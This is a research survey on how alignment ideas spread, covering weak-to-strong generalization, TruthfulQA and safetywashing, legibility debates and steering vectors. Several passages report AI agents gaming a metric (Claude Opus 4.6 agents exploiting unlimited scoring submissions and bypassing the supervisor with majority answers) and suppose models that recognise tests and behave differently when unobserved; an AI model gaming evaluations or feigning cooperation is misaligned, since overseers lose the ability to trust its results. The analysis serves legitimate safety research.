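OpenAI's Superalignment team made the most prominent attempt in December 2023, a few months before the company disbanded the team. The team assumed that people will have to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. Nobody could reliably judge whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run, so RLHF would have no sound judgements to train on.

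Nobody could experiment on this directly, because no such assistant existed. Burns and colleagues complained that earlier researchers had either kept to theory and toy problems or studied people supervising models that people could already judge. They replaced the person with a small model. OpenAI announced the work in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), where the question is simply whether small models can supervise large ones.

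The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. It is the weak supervisor, and its labels contain mistakes.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the strong student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling, the best that the student could be expected to do.

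The metric is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 12 of a possible 30 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.4. The PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and 1 when it matches the ceiling. It becomes unstable when the supervisor and ceiling are close. With a supervisor at 80% and a ceiling at 82%, one point of noise in the student's accuracy moves the PGR by 0.5.

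Training rewards the student for reproducing its teacher's answers, mistakes included, so it isn't obvious that the student should ever beat the teacher. Burns and colleagues hoped that a large pretrained model would already understand the task, so the weak labels would only have to indicate which part of its knowledge to use. They reasoned that a model that can write complicated code probably also has some idea whether the code follows the user's instructions.

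They tested this on models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. The students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

| Task | What the student predicts | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Yes-or-no answers on ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects | Over 20% even across very wide gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | An added "confidence loss" |
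| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% across small gaps | Several small steps instead of one large one |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Which response a person preferred | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on text without labels |

The confidence loss adds a term to training that reinforces the student's own predictions. If the student gives "yes" a fairly high probability and the weak label is "no", ordinary training pushes it towards "no", and the added term pushes it back towards "yes". With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the gap between supervisor and student was small, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. In the chess experiments, a small model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised the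 next, and the largest student ended up much better than if the smallest model had supervised it directly. This chaining barely helped on language and did not help with reward modelling.

Reward modelling is the task closest to how companies train their assistants, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They presented their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

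They also described two ways in which the experiment may be easier than the real problem. First, future models will probably understand very well how people think, which would make it easy for them to copy human errors. Today's large models may not understand a small model's errors that well. Second, the large models had learned from text written by people, so they had already seen human-level performance on these tasks, but nobody will have written down superhuman answers for a future model to read.

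A further difficulty is that measuring PGR requires a ceiling, and the ceiling requires correct answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that no one will have these for tasks that people cannot evaluate, the kind of task the research problem is meant to represent. They used correct answers to evaluate their methods many times during development, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end.

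### What others did with it

Mainstream researchers took up the problem quickly. Burns and colleagues gave a talk on it in 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. The same year, Scherlis and others repeated the setup with models that anyone can download, so researchers outside OpenAI no longer needed its models.

Much of the later work tries to explain why the student improves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student that scores 60% can learn from a teacher that scores 70% and end up at 75%. It attributes the gain to differences in what the two models have learned, which let the student add the teacher's knowledge to its own. The experiments used 12 pairs of downloadable models on 15 of the original language tasks.

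The amount of weak data also matters. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student with 75 weak labels memorised them and did about as well on new examples as its supervisor. With 2,000 it overtook the supervisor. With 20,000 it did so early on, then got worse as training continued. Burns and colleagues had seen something similar. They expected a student with unlimited data to copy its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the performance gap. When they cheated by using the correct answers to decide when to stop training, the PGR on language tasks rose by 15 percentage points.

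*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports the original guess that weak labels bring out what the strong model already knows. Its theorems cover the features, or patterns, that a network's first layer detects, but not what the second layer does with them, and it leaves networks like those in language models to future work. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies labels with a systematic slant, such as medical data that over-represents one type of scanner, and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites versions for image models and for reasoning, and one that uses debate to improve the weak supervision.

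By the definition in this report, the set-up has outlasted its agenda. The reference list of *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) alone contains three papers on it from ICML in 2025 and two from NeurIPS, another leading conference. Machine learning theorists Sanjeev Arora and Nathan Srebro are co-authors of one of them. Researchers don't need to believe in superintelligence to prove a theorem about when a student model outperforms its teacher.

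The largest reported gain came from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 project with Anthropic by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both worked on the 2023 paper. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of preferences between chat responses, and their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the same problem in parallel, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

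That figure needs some discounting because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which gave them many chances to fit the test. They also cheated. For example, one found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and ignored the supervisor, and the researchers disqualified entries of this kind. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method carried over to other data, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. But when the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, the improvement of half a point was within the noise. Wen and colleagues tested only one idea and suspect they had not drawn out the model's knowledge. They also say that the agents' methods tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models they were found on.

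So the metric rose almost to its maximum without any demonstrated benefit to a model in commercial use.

### TruthfulQA

Researchers more often use a benchmark than a whole experimental set-up to make an alignment concern legible. A benchmark is a task and a metric that any developer can run on any model. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed *TruthfulQA* to measure how often language models repeat common misconceptions. A model trained to predict web text can learn to say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because people write that. They called such answers imitative falsehoods, and predicted that models that were better at imitating their training text would produce more of them.

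TruthfulQA contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. To make the test hard, the researchers tried out questions on the largest GPT-3 and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by always replying "No comment". The researchers therefore also scored whether answers were informative.

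The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions in TruthfulQA. A person with internet access and two minutes per question scored 94%. Larger models were generally worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied that you smash a mirror, and the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. To check whether the form of the questions was causing the errors, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions.

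Lin and colleagues made the benchmark easy to use by releasing the questions and code and recommending standard prompts. They added a multiple-choice version, which needs no human judges, and trained a version of GPT-3 to mark free-form answers. Its marks matched those of human judges 90–96% of the time. Other groups soon began running the benchmark, and later versions of the paper include results for models from Anthropic and DeepMind and for two OpenAI models trained on human feedback, including InstructGPT. By 2024 the benchmark was common in experiments on truthfulness and deception.

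Lin and colleagues wrote that a good score would not show that a model was truthful in specialised subjects, in long answers or with a user who was trying to mislead it. They also distinguished truthful models, whose statements match the world, from honest ones, whose statements match what they believe. They thought it would be hard, given the state of research, to determine whether a model really "knows" an answer. Honesty is closer to what people worried about deceptive AI want to measure, but only truthfulness could be checked against reference answers.

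### How much of the score is general ability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether benchmarks like this one measure anything besides a model's capability. If they don't, a company could train a larger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety.

They first needed a single number for capability. They took $m$ models and 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores in a table $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no benchmark counted more because of its units. They then found the first principal component, a set of weights $v$ of total length 1 that makes the weighted scores differ as much as possible between models. Model $i$'s capability score is

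$$s_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\,v_j .$$

If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, the weights mostly have the same sign and $s_i$ measures general ability. Among the 26 chat models studied, $s_i$ accounted for 70.8% of the variation in scores across the 12 benchmarks.

Finally they compared how the models rank on $s$ with how they rank on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, it is

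$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Suppose that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on safety. Two of the differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. Ren and colleagues report the results as percentages, scored so that higher always means safer:

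| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on scalable oversight | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes about social groups | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Conduct in text-based adventure games | −49.9% |
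| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. TruthfulQA therefore ranks chat models much as another test of general ability would. Its scores also had a correlation of 83.1% with the amount of computing used to train the models.

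This reverses the 2021 finding that larger models did worse. Fine-tuning on human feedback can't fully explain the reversal, because the correlation was still 69.7% among pretrained models without it. Lin and colleagues had acknowledged that some questions might exploit weaknesses that larger models would overcome. The questions had also been public for almost three years, so some of the newer models may have seen them in training.

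A high correlation does not show that a benchmark measures the wrong thing. More capable models know more, so they may repeat fewer myths, which benefits users. Companies that can afford to train large models may also do more to make them truthful. Ren and colleagues argue only that a rising score is no evidence that anyone has done anything for safety beyond building a better model. They also found that the results were hard to predict from intuitive arguments about what a benchmark measures. The Brier score, which measures whether a model's stated confidence is accurate, had a 95.5% correlation with ordinary accuracy, while another measure of the same property had a 20.1% correlation.

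They add that authors' warnings have little effect on how others use a benchmark. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions meant only as a contrast to the real test, but Google DeepMind reported its models' scores on them as a measure of safety. People can copy a benchmark in an afternoon without reading its section on limitations.

### Ideas that suffer in translation

Richard Ngo thinks the effort to make alignment research legible to machine learning researchers was largely a mistake. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, from February 2026, he describes two communities with different basic concepts, or ontologies. Alignment researchers talked about corrigibility and about systems that might acquire goals of their own. Machine learning researchers of the 2010s thought of a goal as a reward function that an engineer writes down. Even giving an AI an instruction in plain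 language did not fit their concepts.

Ngo's main example of an idea damaged by translation into machine-learning terms is "goal misgeneralization", in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its goal does not. Suppose an agent learns to escape from mazes whose exit is always a green door. In a new maze with a green door that leads nowhere, it skilfully finds that door. "Go to the exit" and "go to the green door" fit the training equally well, yet the name implies that the agent drew the wrong conclusion. Ngo thinks the deeper problem is that "correct generalization isn't a well-defined concept". The translation turned a question about what a goal is into an error rate that engineers could try to reduce.

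Ngo says the work was also unrewarding. Machine learning researchers raised objections that seemed nitpicky, and those who accepted an idea in principle seldom followed it through, partly because that would have affected their careers. He now values his own paper explaining alignment in deep learning terms much less than he did. He believed from the start that weak-to-strong generalization was unpromising because it was confined to the concepts of machine learning. He criticised it inside OpenAI and regrets not doing so publicly. A commenter recalled that the framing was chosen to let machine learning researchers contribute to alignment, and said this had not worked.

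The commenter's verdict is compatible with the long list of follow-up papers. Machine learning researchers contributed a great deal to the problem as stated, but much of the follow-up is about when a student beats its teacher, and relatively little is about whether the student resembles a superhuman model. Burns and colleagues did call for more realistic versions of the experiment and made this a priority. The people best placed to build those versions were those who cared about the experiment's purpose, and several of them left OpenAI in 2024.

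Ngo gives the best replies to his own argument. He says that mainstream researchers are good at pushing alignment researchers to be more precise and to connect their work with the existing literature. This happened with weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues could relate their problem to decades of work on learning from unreliable labels, and their confidence loss resembles a technique from 2004. Turning an idea into an experiment also helps keep researchers from holding on to a false idea because it is elegant.

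Ngo is less sure that translation into machine-learning terms hurt the idea of "out-of-context reasoning", a model's ability to use information it absorbed in training when nothing in the prompt mentions it. For example, a model that had read about a safety test during training might recognise the test and behave accordingly. Owain Evans, who co-wrote TruthfulQA, made the translation, and Ngo says this seems to have helped Evans and others do interesting experiments. The difference from goal misgeneralization may be that a test can settle whether a model can reason out of context, whereas people have to agree on what counts as a goal before a test can show whether one has misgeneralized.

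### Easy problems

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, blames the field's choice of problems more than its failure to translate its work for mainstream machine learning. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he compares the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

He imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge. After a few months she understands why it is hard, sees that she has made no headway, and switches to policy. Bob works on debate and produces a few small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. His results are easy to see, though it is hard to measure whether they have reduced the danger from AI. If this happens across a whole field, most of the people left will be working on problems that were easy to make progress on.

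Wentworth thinks company leaders select in the same way. A chief executive who wants to build general AI quickly and needs a safety strategy will prefer an adviser whose theory is compatible with going fast. He also thinks individuals turn away from the hard part of a problem within seconds of noticing it, then find reasons to study something easier. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics PhD and having them form their own community.

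His selection model assumes that the easy problems are the wrong ones, as he acknowledges, and he refers readers to other essays for the argument. One reviewer replied that much of what he calls searching under the streetlight is sound prioritisation, because it makes sense to work where progress is possible. Another thought that people with good taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity, without confronting the central problem directly.

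Still, if Wentworth is right about selection, the survival of legible work isn't evidence of its value either way. Bob's results would accumulate whether or not debate is a good idea. Automated research could strengthen this selection. Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision because it has a single, objective measure of success that the agents could try to raise, and Anthropic says that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. If agents can work on such problems for $22 an hour, these problems will receive far more work than the rest. Wen and colleagues hope instead that handing over the well-specified problems will free people to work on the vague ones. That depends on whether funders will pay people to work on problems where, like Alice, they may have nothing to show.

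### Problems that leaders can understand

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai argues that solving highly legible safety problems may do no good, or even cause harm. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it, though he expects that researchers and funders often miss the same problems they do. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while they can see an unsolved safety problem, so solving the problems they recognise can bring the release forward. If a company would otherwise have released a system in four years, speeding up that work by a year leaves one year less to work on the problems its leaders do not recognise. Dai concludes that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

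Dai partly disagrees with Ngo, since Dai gives the highest priority to explaining neglected problems to outsiders. Both could be right if a problem can be explained to leaders before machine learning researchers can turn it into a benchmark. But in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list he published a few days later, Dai found it hard not to feel some hopelessness about explaining all the problems, and suggested that future AI advisers might be easier to convince.

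One commenter questioned the assumption that leaders stop when they see a problem. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. This very visible failure did not deter one customer, but leaders might react differently to a failure that threatened them. If leaders never delay deployment over problems they can see, Dai's reason for avoiding legible problems no longer applies, because solving them would not make deployment happen sooner.

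Another commenter agreed with Dai's conclusion, but because he thought that progress on legible problems often makes the obscure ones worse. His central example was RLHF. Dai himself presents Christiano's defence of RLHF, that solving a hard problem may require solving an easier one first. Dai would ask whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

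### Situational awareness

The concept of "situational awareness" spread beyond the people who thought of it without a task, metric or baseline, so legibility to mainstream machine learning is not necessary for an idea to spread. Situational awareness means a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as that it is an AI and that people are training or testing it. It made little sense in the machine learning of the 2010s, where an agent learned to act in an environment and nobody expected it to have a view of the people who built it.

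Ngo's impression is that Ilya Sutskever began to take the idea seriously after Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a talk about it at OpenAI, and that this was one of the main reasons he moved into alignment research. If so, an idea that came without an experiment helped produce the weak-to-strong paper. The paper's experiment does not test the idea, so a student model that knew it was being tested and had its own aims could score a PGR of 1 and behave differently later.

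Most machine learning researchers adopted the term "situational awareness" after language models began to show it, for instance by remarking that a task looked like a test. Ngo counts this as a case of alignment concepts winning because they describe language models better. His other example is giving an AI instructions, which became ordinary once companies trained models to follow them. Both concepts caught on because of how models behaved, after years of translating them for mainstream researchers had not worked. Ngo also lists corrigibility among the older concepts but does not claim the same success for it.

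A term can spread this way without much of the theory behind it. Ngo says that machine learning researchers have added "situational awareness" to their vocabulary without working out how it fits, and that most of them would give a confused answer if asked how a model comes to have it.

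## The cost of trying a tool: the case of steering vectors

Adoption cost, the last of the four proposed explanations for why some outputs survive, is mainly the time researchers spend installing, running and judging methods, most of which turn out not to help. Anyone can start using a term like "situational awareness" without that work.

### When a tool is worth trying

Let $p$ be a newcomer's estimate of the chance that a tool will help, $b$ the benefit if it does, and $c$ the cost of finding out. The newcomer has a reason to try the tool when

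$$p \times b > c.$$

Suppose two tools would each save a researcher 40 working days if they worked. Testing the first takes half a day, and testing the second takes 20 days. The first is worth trying if its chance of working is above 0.5/40, a little over 1%, but the second is worth trying only if its chance is above 20/40, or 50%. Someone who gives both tools a 5% chance will try the first and ignore the second, although the benefit is the same, so only people who already expect the second tool to work will test it.

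The researcher could also spend that month on 40 tools that take an afternoon each. If each independently had a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be $1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87$.

Finding out whether a tool is useful may take much less time than mastering it. A program may take a year to learn well, but people can see its value in an hour if its first example solves a problem they have. Logical induction is closer to the opposite case. A good mathematician might learn the definition in a week, but no experiment could then show whether it would help with a neural network.

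The factors in the other three explanations affect the same inequality. People who reject a tool's premises give it a low $p$. An interface lowers $c$ because newcomers don't have to rebuild everything around the tool, and a familiar metric lowers it because they can tell sooner whether the tool works. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of $c$. Steering vectors are a useful test case because they came out of an agenda with disputed premises but take almost no effort to try.

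### How steering works

A steering vector is a direction that users add to a model's activations to change its behaviour without retraining it. Modern language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each word of the text, and each layer reads these lists and adds to them. GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers and lists of 1,600 numbers.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, describe a method called activation addition, or ActAdd:

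1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate".
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations just before some layer $l$.
3. Subtract one set from the other to get the steering vector, $v = h_l(p_+) - h_l(p_-)$.
4. When the model processes a user's text, replace $h_l$ with $h_l + c\,v$, where $c$ sets the strength, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

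They illustrate the arithmetic with an imaginary model with only one number per word. Just before layer 6, the numbers for "I love dogs" are 20, 35 and 5, and the number for "wedding" is 36. With $c=1$ and an empty second prompt, the steered numbers are 56, 35 and 5. Only the first word's number has changed, but later layers use it when they process the other words, so the rest of the text drifts towards weddings.

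In one example, GPT-2-XL completed the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult. After researchers added the love-minus-hate vector, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

The method doesn't specify the layer or the strength, so users find them by trying several values. A strength of 100 turned the output into broken fragments about weddings. The "Love" vector also failed when the researchers did not subtract "Hate". A plausible reason is that the activations for any prompt contain a lot that is unrelated to its meaning, and subtracting a similar prompt removes most of it.

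At the best layer, the wedding vector made over 90% of GPT-2-XL's continuations mention weddings, compared with about 2% without it. Turner and colleagues then tried the love-minus-hate vector on two newer models, OPT from Meta and Llama 3, also from Meta. They measured how toxic the models' continuations were and how often the models could continue a film review with the opposite sentiment:

| Test | Model | Unsteered | Steered |
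|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | Llama 3 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Negative review turned positive | OPT | 44.5% | 56.4% |
| Negative review turned positive | Llama 3 | 41.7% | 66.9% |
| Positive review turned negative | OPT | 17.5% | 43.2% |
| Positive review turned negative | Llama 3 | 13.8% | 26.8% |

These effects are real but moderate. Turner and colleagues claim the best result so far for turning negative reviews positive, but that claim depends on results from Llama 3. On OPT, an older method called PREADD succeeded 62.4% of the time, though its text was more than three times as disfluent. On this task, steering made the text about 1.5 to 3 times as disfluent as the unsteered model's.

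They tested the wedding vector for side effects on almost 30,000 factual prompts, and it hardly changed how often the model answered correctly. But making a model talk about weddings is a mild intervention, and they did not test whether steering damages reasoning.

### What it costs to try

Steering only runs a model forward, from input to output. Fine-tuning also has to work backward through the network to decide how to adjust the weights, which takes more memory, and it needs training examples, while ActAdd needs two prompts. Turner and colleagues ran their experiments on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and found most of their example prompt pairs in minutes. Several of the most striking results came in Turner's first hour with the technique.

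The search for good settings is small too. The researchers usually tried strengths between 3 and 20 and layers between 6 and 24. Trying every whole-number combination would mean only 342 tests, each requiring a few sentences of generated text. The same settings tended to work from one use to the next, so users rarely have to repeat the search. *ActAdd steering language models without optimization*, an earlier summary, estimates that the extra running time, as a proportion of the total, falls as models get larger.

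The code is short. This program computes a love-minus-hate vector for GPT-2-XL and generates steered text:

```
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-xl")
place = "blocks.6.hook_resid_pre"      # just before layer 6

_, cache = model.run_with_cache([" love", " hate"])
vector = cache[place][0] - cache[place][1]

def steer(activations, hook):
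    if activations.shape[1] > 1:       # only while reading the prompt
        activations[:, :vector.shape[0]] += 5 * vector
    return activations

with model.hooks(fwd_hooks=[(place, steer)]):
    print(model.generate("I hate you because", max_new_tokens=40))
```

The code is this short because of TransformerLens, a free library by Joseph Bloom and Neel Nanda (2022) for studying the insides of language models. Researchers could already interrupt a model between layers with standard software, but each family of models arranges and names its parts differently, so they first had to read that family's code to find the right place. TransformerLens loads many freely available models into one layout, where the same name always refers to the same point. To steer a different model, researchers can often change only the model's name, then search again for a layer and a strength.

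In the example of the two tools, a researcher who gives a tool a 5% chance of saving 40 days expects to gain two days by trying it. She would not try it if she first needed three days to work out how to reach the model's activations, but she would if a library cut that to an afternoon. Whoever writes the library does that work once and saves time for everyone who uses it afterwards, including people whose ideas were too unlikely to succeed to justify three days of setup.

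Turner and colleagues used TransformerLens for their experiments, and one of them, Monte MacDiarmid, wrote most of their own code. They might well have managed without the library. It probably matters more to people who are only curious than to a team that has already decided to spend months on a project.

ActAdd does require access to the model's activations. Companies that sold access to their models over the internet generally did not provide this in 2023, so the method was easy to try only for people working with models they could download. Shared code would not have helped someone whose product ran on GPT-4.

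### Does releasing code cause reuse?

Turner and colleagues released their code and a notebook that reproduces their examples, so readers could try the method before deciding whether to believe the paper. Without released code, a reader has to rebuild the method from its description. In 2019, the machine learning researcher Edward Raff reported that he had tried to do this for 255 papers, without using the original code, and had succeeded with just under two-thirds. For the rest, a newcomer would have spent time trying to build the method and ended up with nothing to test.

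This makes it plausible that released code increases reuse, but the evidence on citations is weaker than it looks. Patrick Vandewalle found in 2012 that image-processing papers were cited more when their code was available online. Several things could produce that correlation:

- Readers may cite the paper because they could run the code.
- Authors may be more willing to publish code when they are confident in the result, and good results attract citations anyway.
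- Large, well-known groups may have more time to tidy up their code as well as more readers.
- A paper that is already popular may bring in so many requests that its authors eventually release the code.

Only the first is an effect of releasing code. A study could come closer to the cause by following papers whose code was released late and checking whether their citations then rose faster than those of similar papers that never released any. It would still measure citations, and researchers often cite methods they have not run. The effect of releasing code is also hard to isolate in the case of steering, because ActAdd had a simple idea and entertaining examples as well as free code.

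### Shard theory

Steering came out of an agenda that tried to explain where values come from. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set it out in *Shard Theory*, a series of posts that began in July 2022. Alex Turner, whose theorems on power-seeking Shimi discussed, was by then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley.

The theory begins with people, and CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, which makes the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or tell a joke, more likely in similar situations. The theory calls a learned influence like this a shard, and holds that a person's values are a large collection of shards, each active only in some contexts.

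Pope and colleagues think reinforcement learning does something similar to AI systems. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* defines shards in networks as computations that steer behaviour in particular contexts, and describes the aim as working out how training choices determine the values a system learns. One of the original posts is titled "Reward is not the optimization target", because on this view an agent trained on a reward ends up with whatever habits of thought the reward strengthened, and does not necessarily want the reward itself.

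This supports a more hopeful view of alignment than MIRI's. Soares and Fallenstein worried about an agent that pursues a single goal as hard as it can. If agents instead have many context-dependent values, developers might grow good ones by reinforcing the right behaviour when the agent does it for the right reasons. Critics replied that the theory's sound claims mostly restated existing work on the brain, and that reinforcement could just as easily teach an agent to appear cooperative to the people rewarding it.

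The theory also led to an experiment. If an agent has a single overall goal, that goal is presumably in its fixed weights. But if different situations activate different shards, the active goal should show up in the activations, and changing the activations should change the goal. Turner's team tried this on a small network trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They recorded its activations with and without the cheese and used the difference to make the mouse ignore cheese. Then they moved on to GPT-2-XL.

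### Why users don't need the theory

Someone who steers a model only needs to believe that adding a given vector to a given layer makes the outputs more like what they want, and they can check that in minutes. They can use the method even if they believe the mouse in the maze-solving experiments never had a goal.

Other researchers developed similar methods without needing shard theory. Researchers working on image generators had been adding a "smile" direction to pictures of faces since 2016. In 2022, Nishant Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors for language models using an optimisation process that had to be rerun for each new vector. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a method like ActAdd to make a model more truthful.

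Turner and colleagues dropped most of the theory themselves when they wrote for machine learning researchers. They changed the technique's name from "algebraic value editing" to "activation addition", and described the old name as "more theory-laden" in the summary of their new experiments. In the paper, they explain the results with the linear representation hypothesis, the widely held idea that a network represents a concept such as love or anger as a direction in its activations. The original motivation remains only in their speculation near the end that steering changes the "currently active mixture of goals and priorities".

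The success of steering is weak evidence for shard theory for the same reason. A direction for "love" could exist in a network with many shards, one goal, or no goals at all. Shard theory contributed by helping its proponents decide what to try, but their findings do not depend on it.

### Persona vectors and other recent uses

Steering has since spread well beyond Turner's team. The best-known successor averages over many prompt pairs instead of relying on one. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took pairs of examples that did and did not show some behaviour, such as factual answers and made-up ones, and computed

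$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_l(p_i^+) - h_l(p_i^-)\big).$$

A vector made from a single pair of prompts picks up accidental differences between them. Those differences tend to cancel over many pairs, while the difference the pairs share remains. Rimsky and colleagues added the vector at every position after the user's prompt, whereas ActAdd had changed only a few positions near the start. Turner co-wrote their paper, so under this report's definition it partly continues the original work.

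In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, extended the approach to character traits in a model, such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Nathan Lambert describes their method in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The user supplies only a description of the trait in ordinary language, and an automatic process uses it to produce one group of responses that shows the trait and one that does not. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations. This automation lowers $c$ again, because users no longer have to write good pairs of prompts by hand.

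Persona vectors have at least two uses:

- Subtracting the vector suppresses the trait. This can help after fine-tuning, which sometimes changes a model's character in ways its developers did not intend.
- Measuring how far the current activations point along the vector, $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$, lets a developer monitor the trait while the model is running, without changing anything.

Others have built on this work. Lambert describes a study that applied the same process to the Big Five, the personality dimensions psychologists use most, and extracted a vector for each end of each dimension, ten in all. The study found that the vectors could be combined by addition and subtraction. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses the persona vectors dataset to compare steering methods by how strongly they produce a trait and how coherent the text remains.

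Most recent work on steering has nothing to do with an AI's values. *SteerVLM* (2025) applies steering to models that handle images as well as text. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) tries to control a model's language and behaviour together. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) uses steering to write artificial examples for training systems that detect unsafe text. All three cite the paper by Turner and colleagues and use its technique. Researchers now use steering without relying on shard theory, whatever happens to the theory.

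Steering vectors are also easy for people with bad intentions to use. Turner and colleagues warned that if safety training only makes unwanted behaviour unlikely, without removing it, steering might bring it back. Their examples include vectors that made GPT-2-XL abusive or prone to conspiracy theories.

### Steering against plain prompting

The adoption rule predicts which tools people will try, but whether they keep using one depends on how it compares with the alternatives. Asking a chatbot to change what it says is easier than using steering vectors. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that prompting is "more flexible and even cheaper".

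Their evidence that steering sometimes does better than prompting was thin. In the toxicity test, prompting raised OPT's score from 0.134 to 0.200 and made its text much less fluent. But OPT is a pretrained model without the further training that makes chatbots follow instructions. In another test, they put the word "weddings" before every sentence and measured how well GPT-2-XL predicted what followed. Both the extra word and the steering vector helped on sentences about weddings. On unrelated sentences, the extra word raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 13%, while the vector barely changed it. This is good evidence that steering does something other than insert a word. But it is weak evidence about prompting in practice, since a person who wanted text about weddings would write a sentence asking for it.

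AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, made a more direct comparison. It covers 500 concepts, and the task is to make a model bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary requests. The researchers tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. Another language model gave each answer between 0 and 2 points for each of three things: how well it included the concept, how well it followed the request, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

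$$s = \frac{3}{1/s_1 + 1/s_2 + 1/s_3},$$

and it is 0 if any of them is 0. A method that mentions weddings constantly but ignores the user's question therefore scores nothing. An answer with 1 point for the concept and 2 for each of the others scores 1.5.

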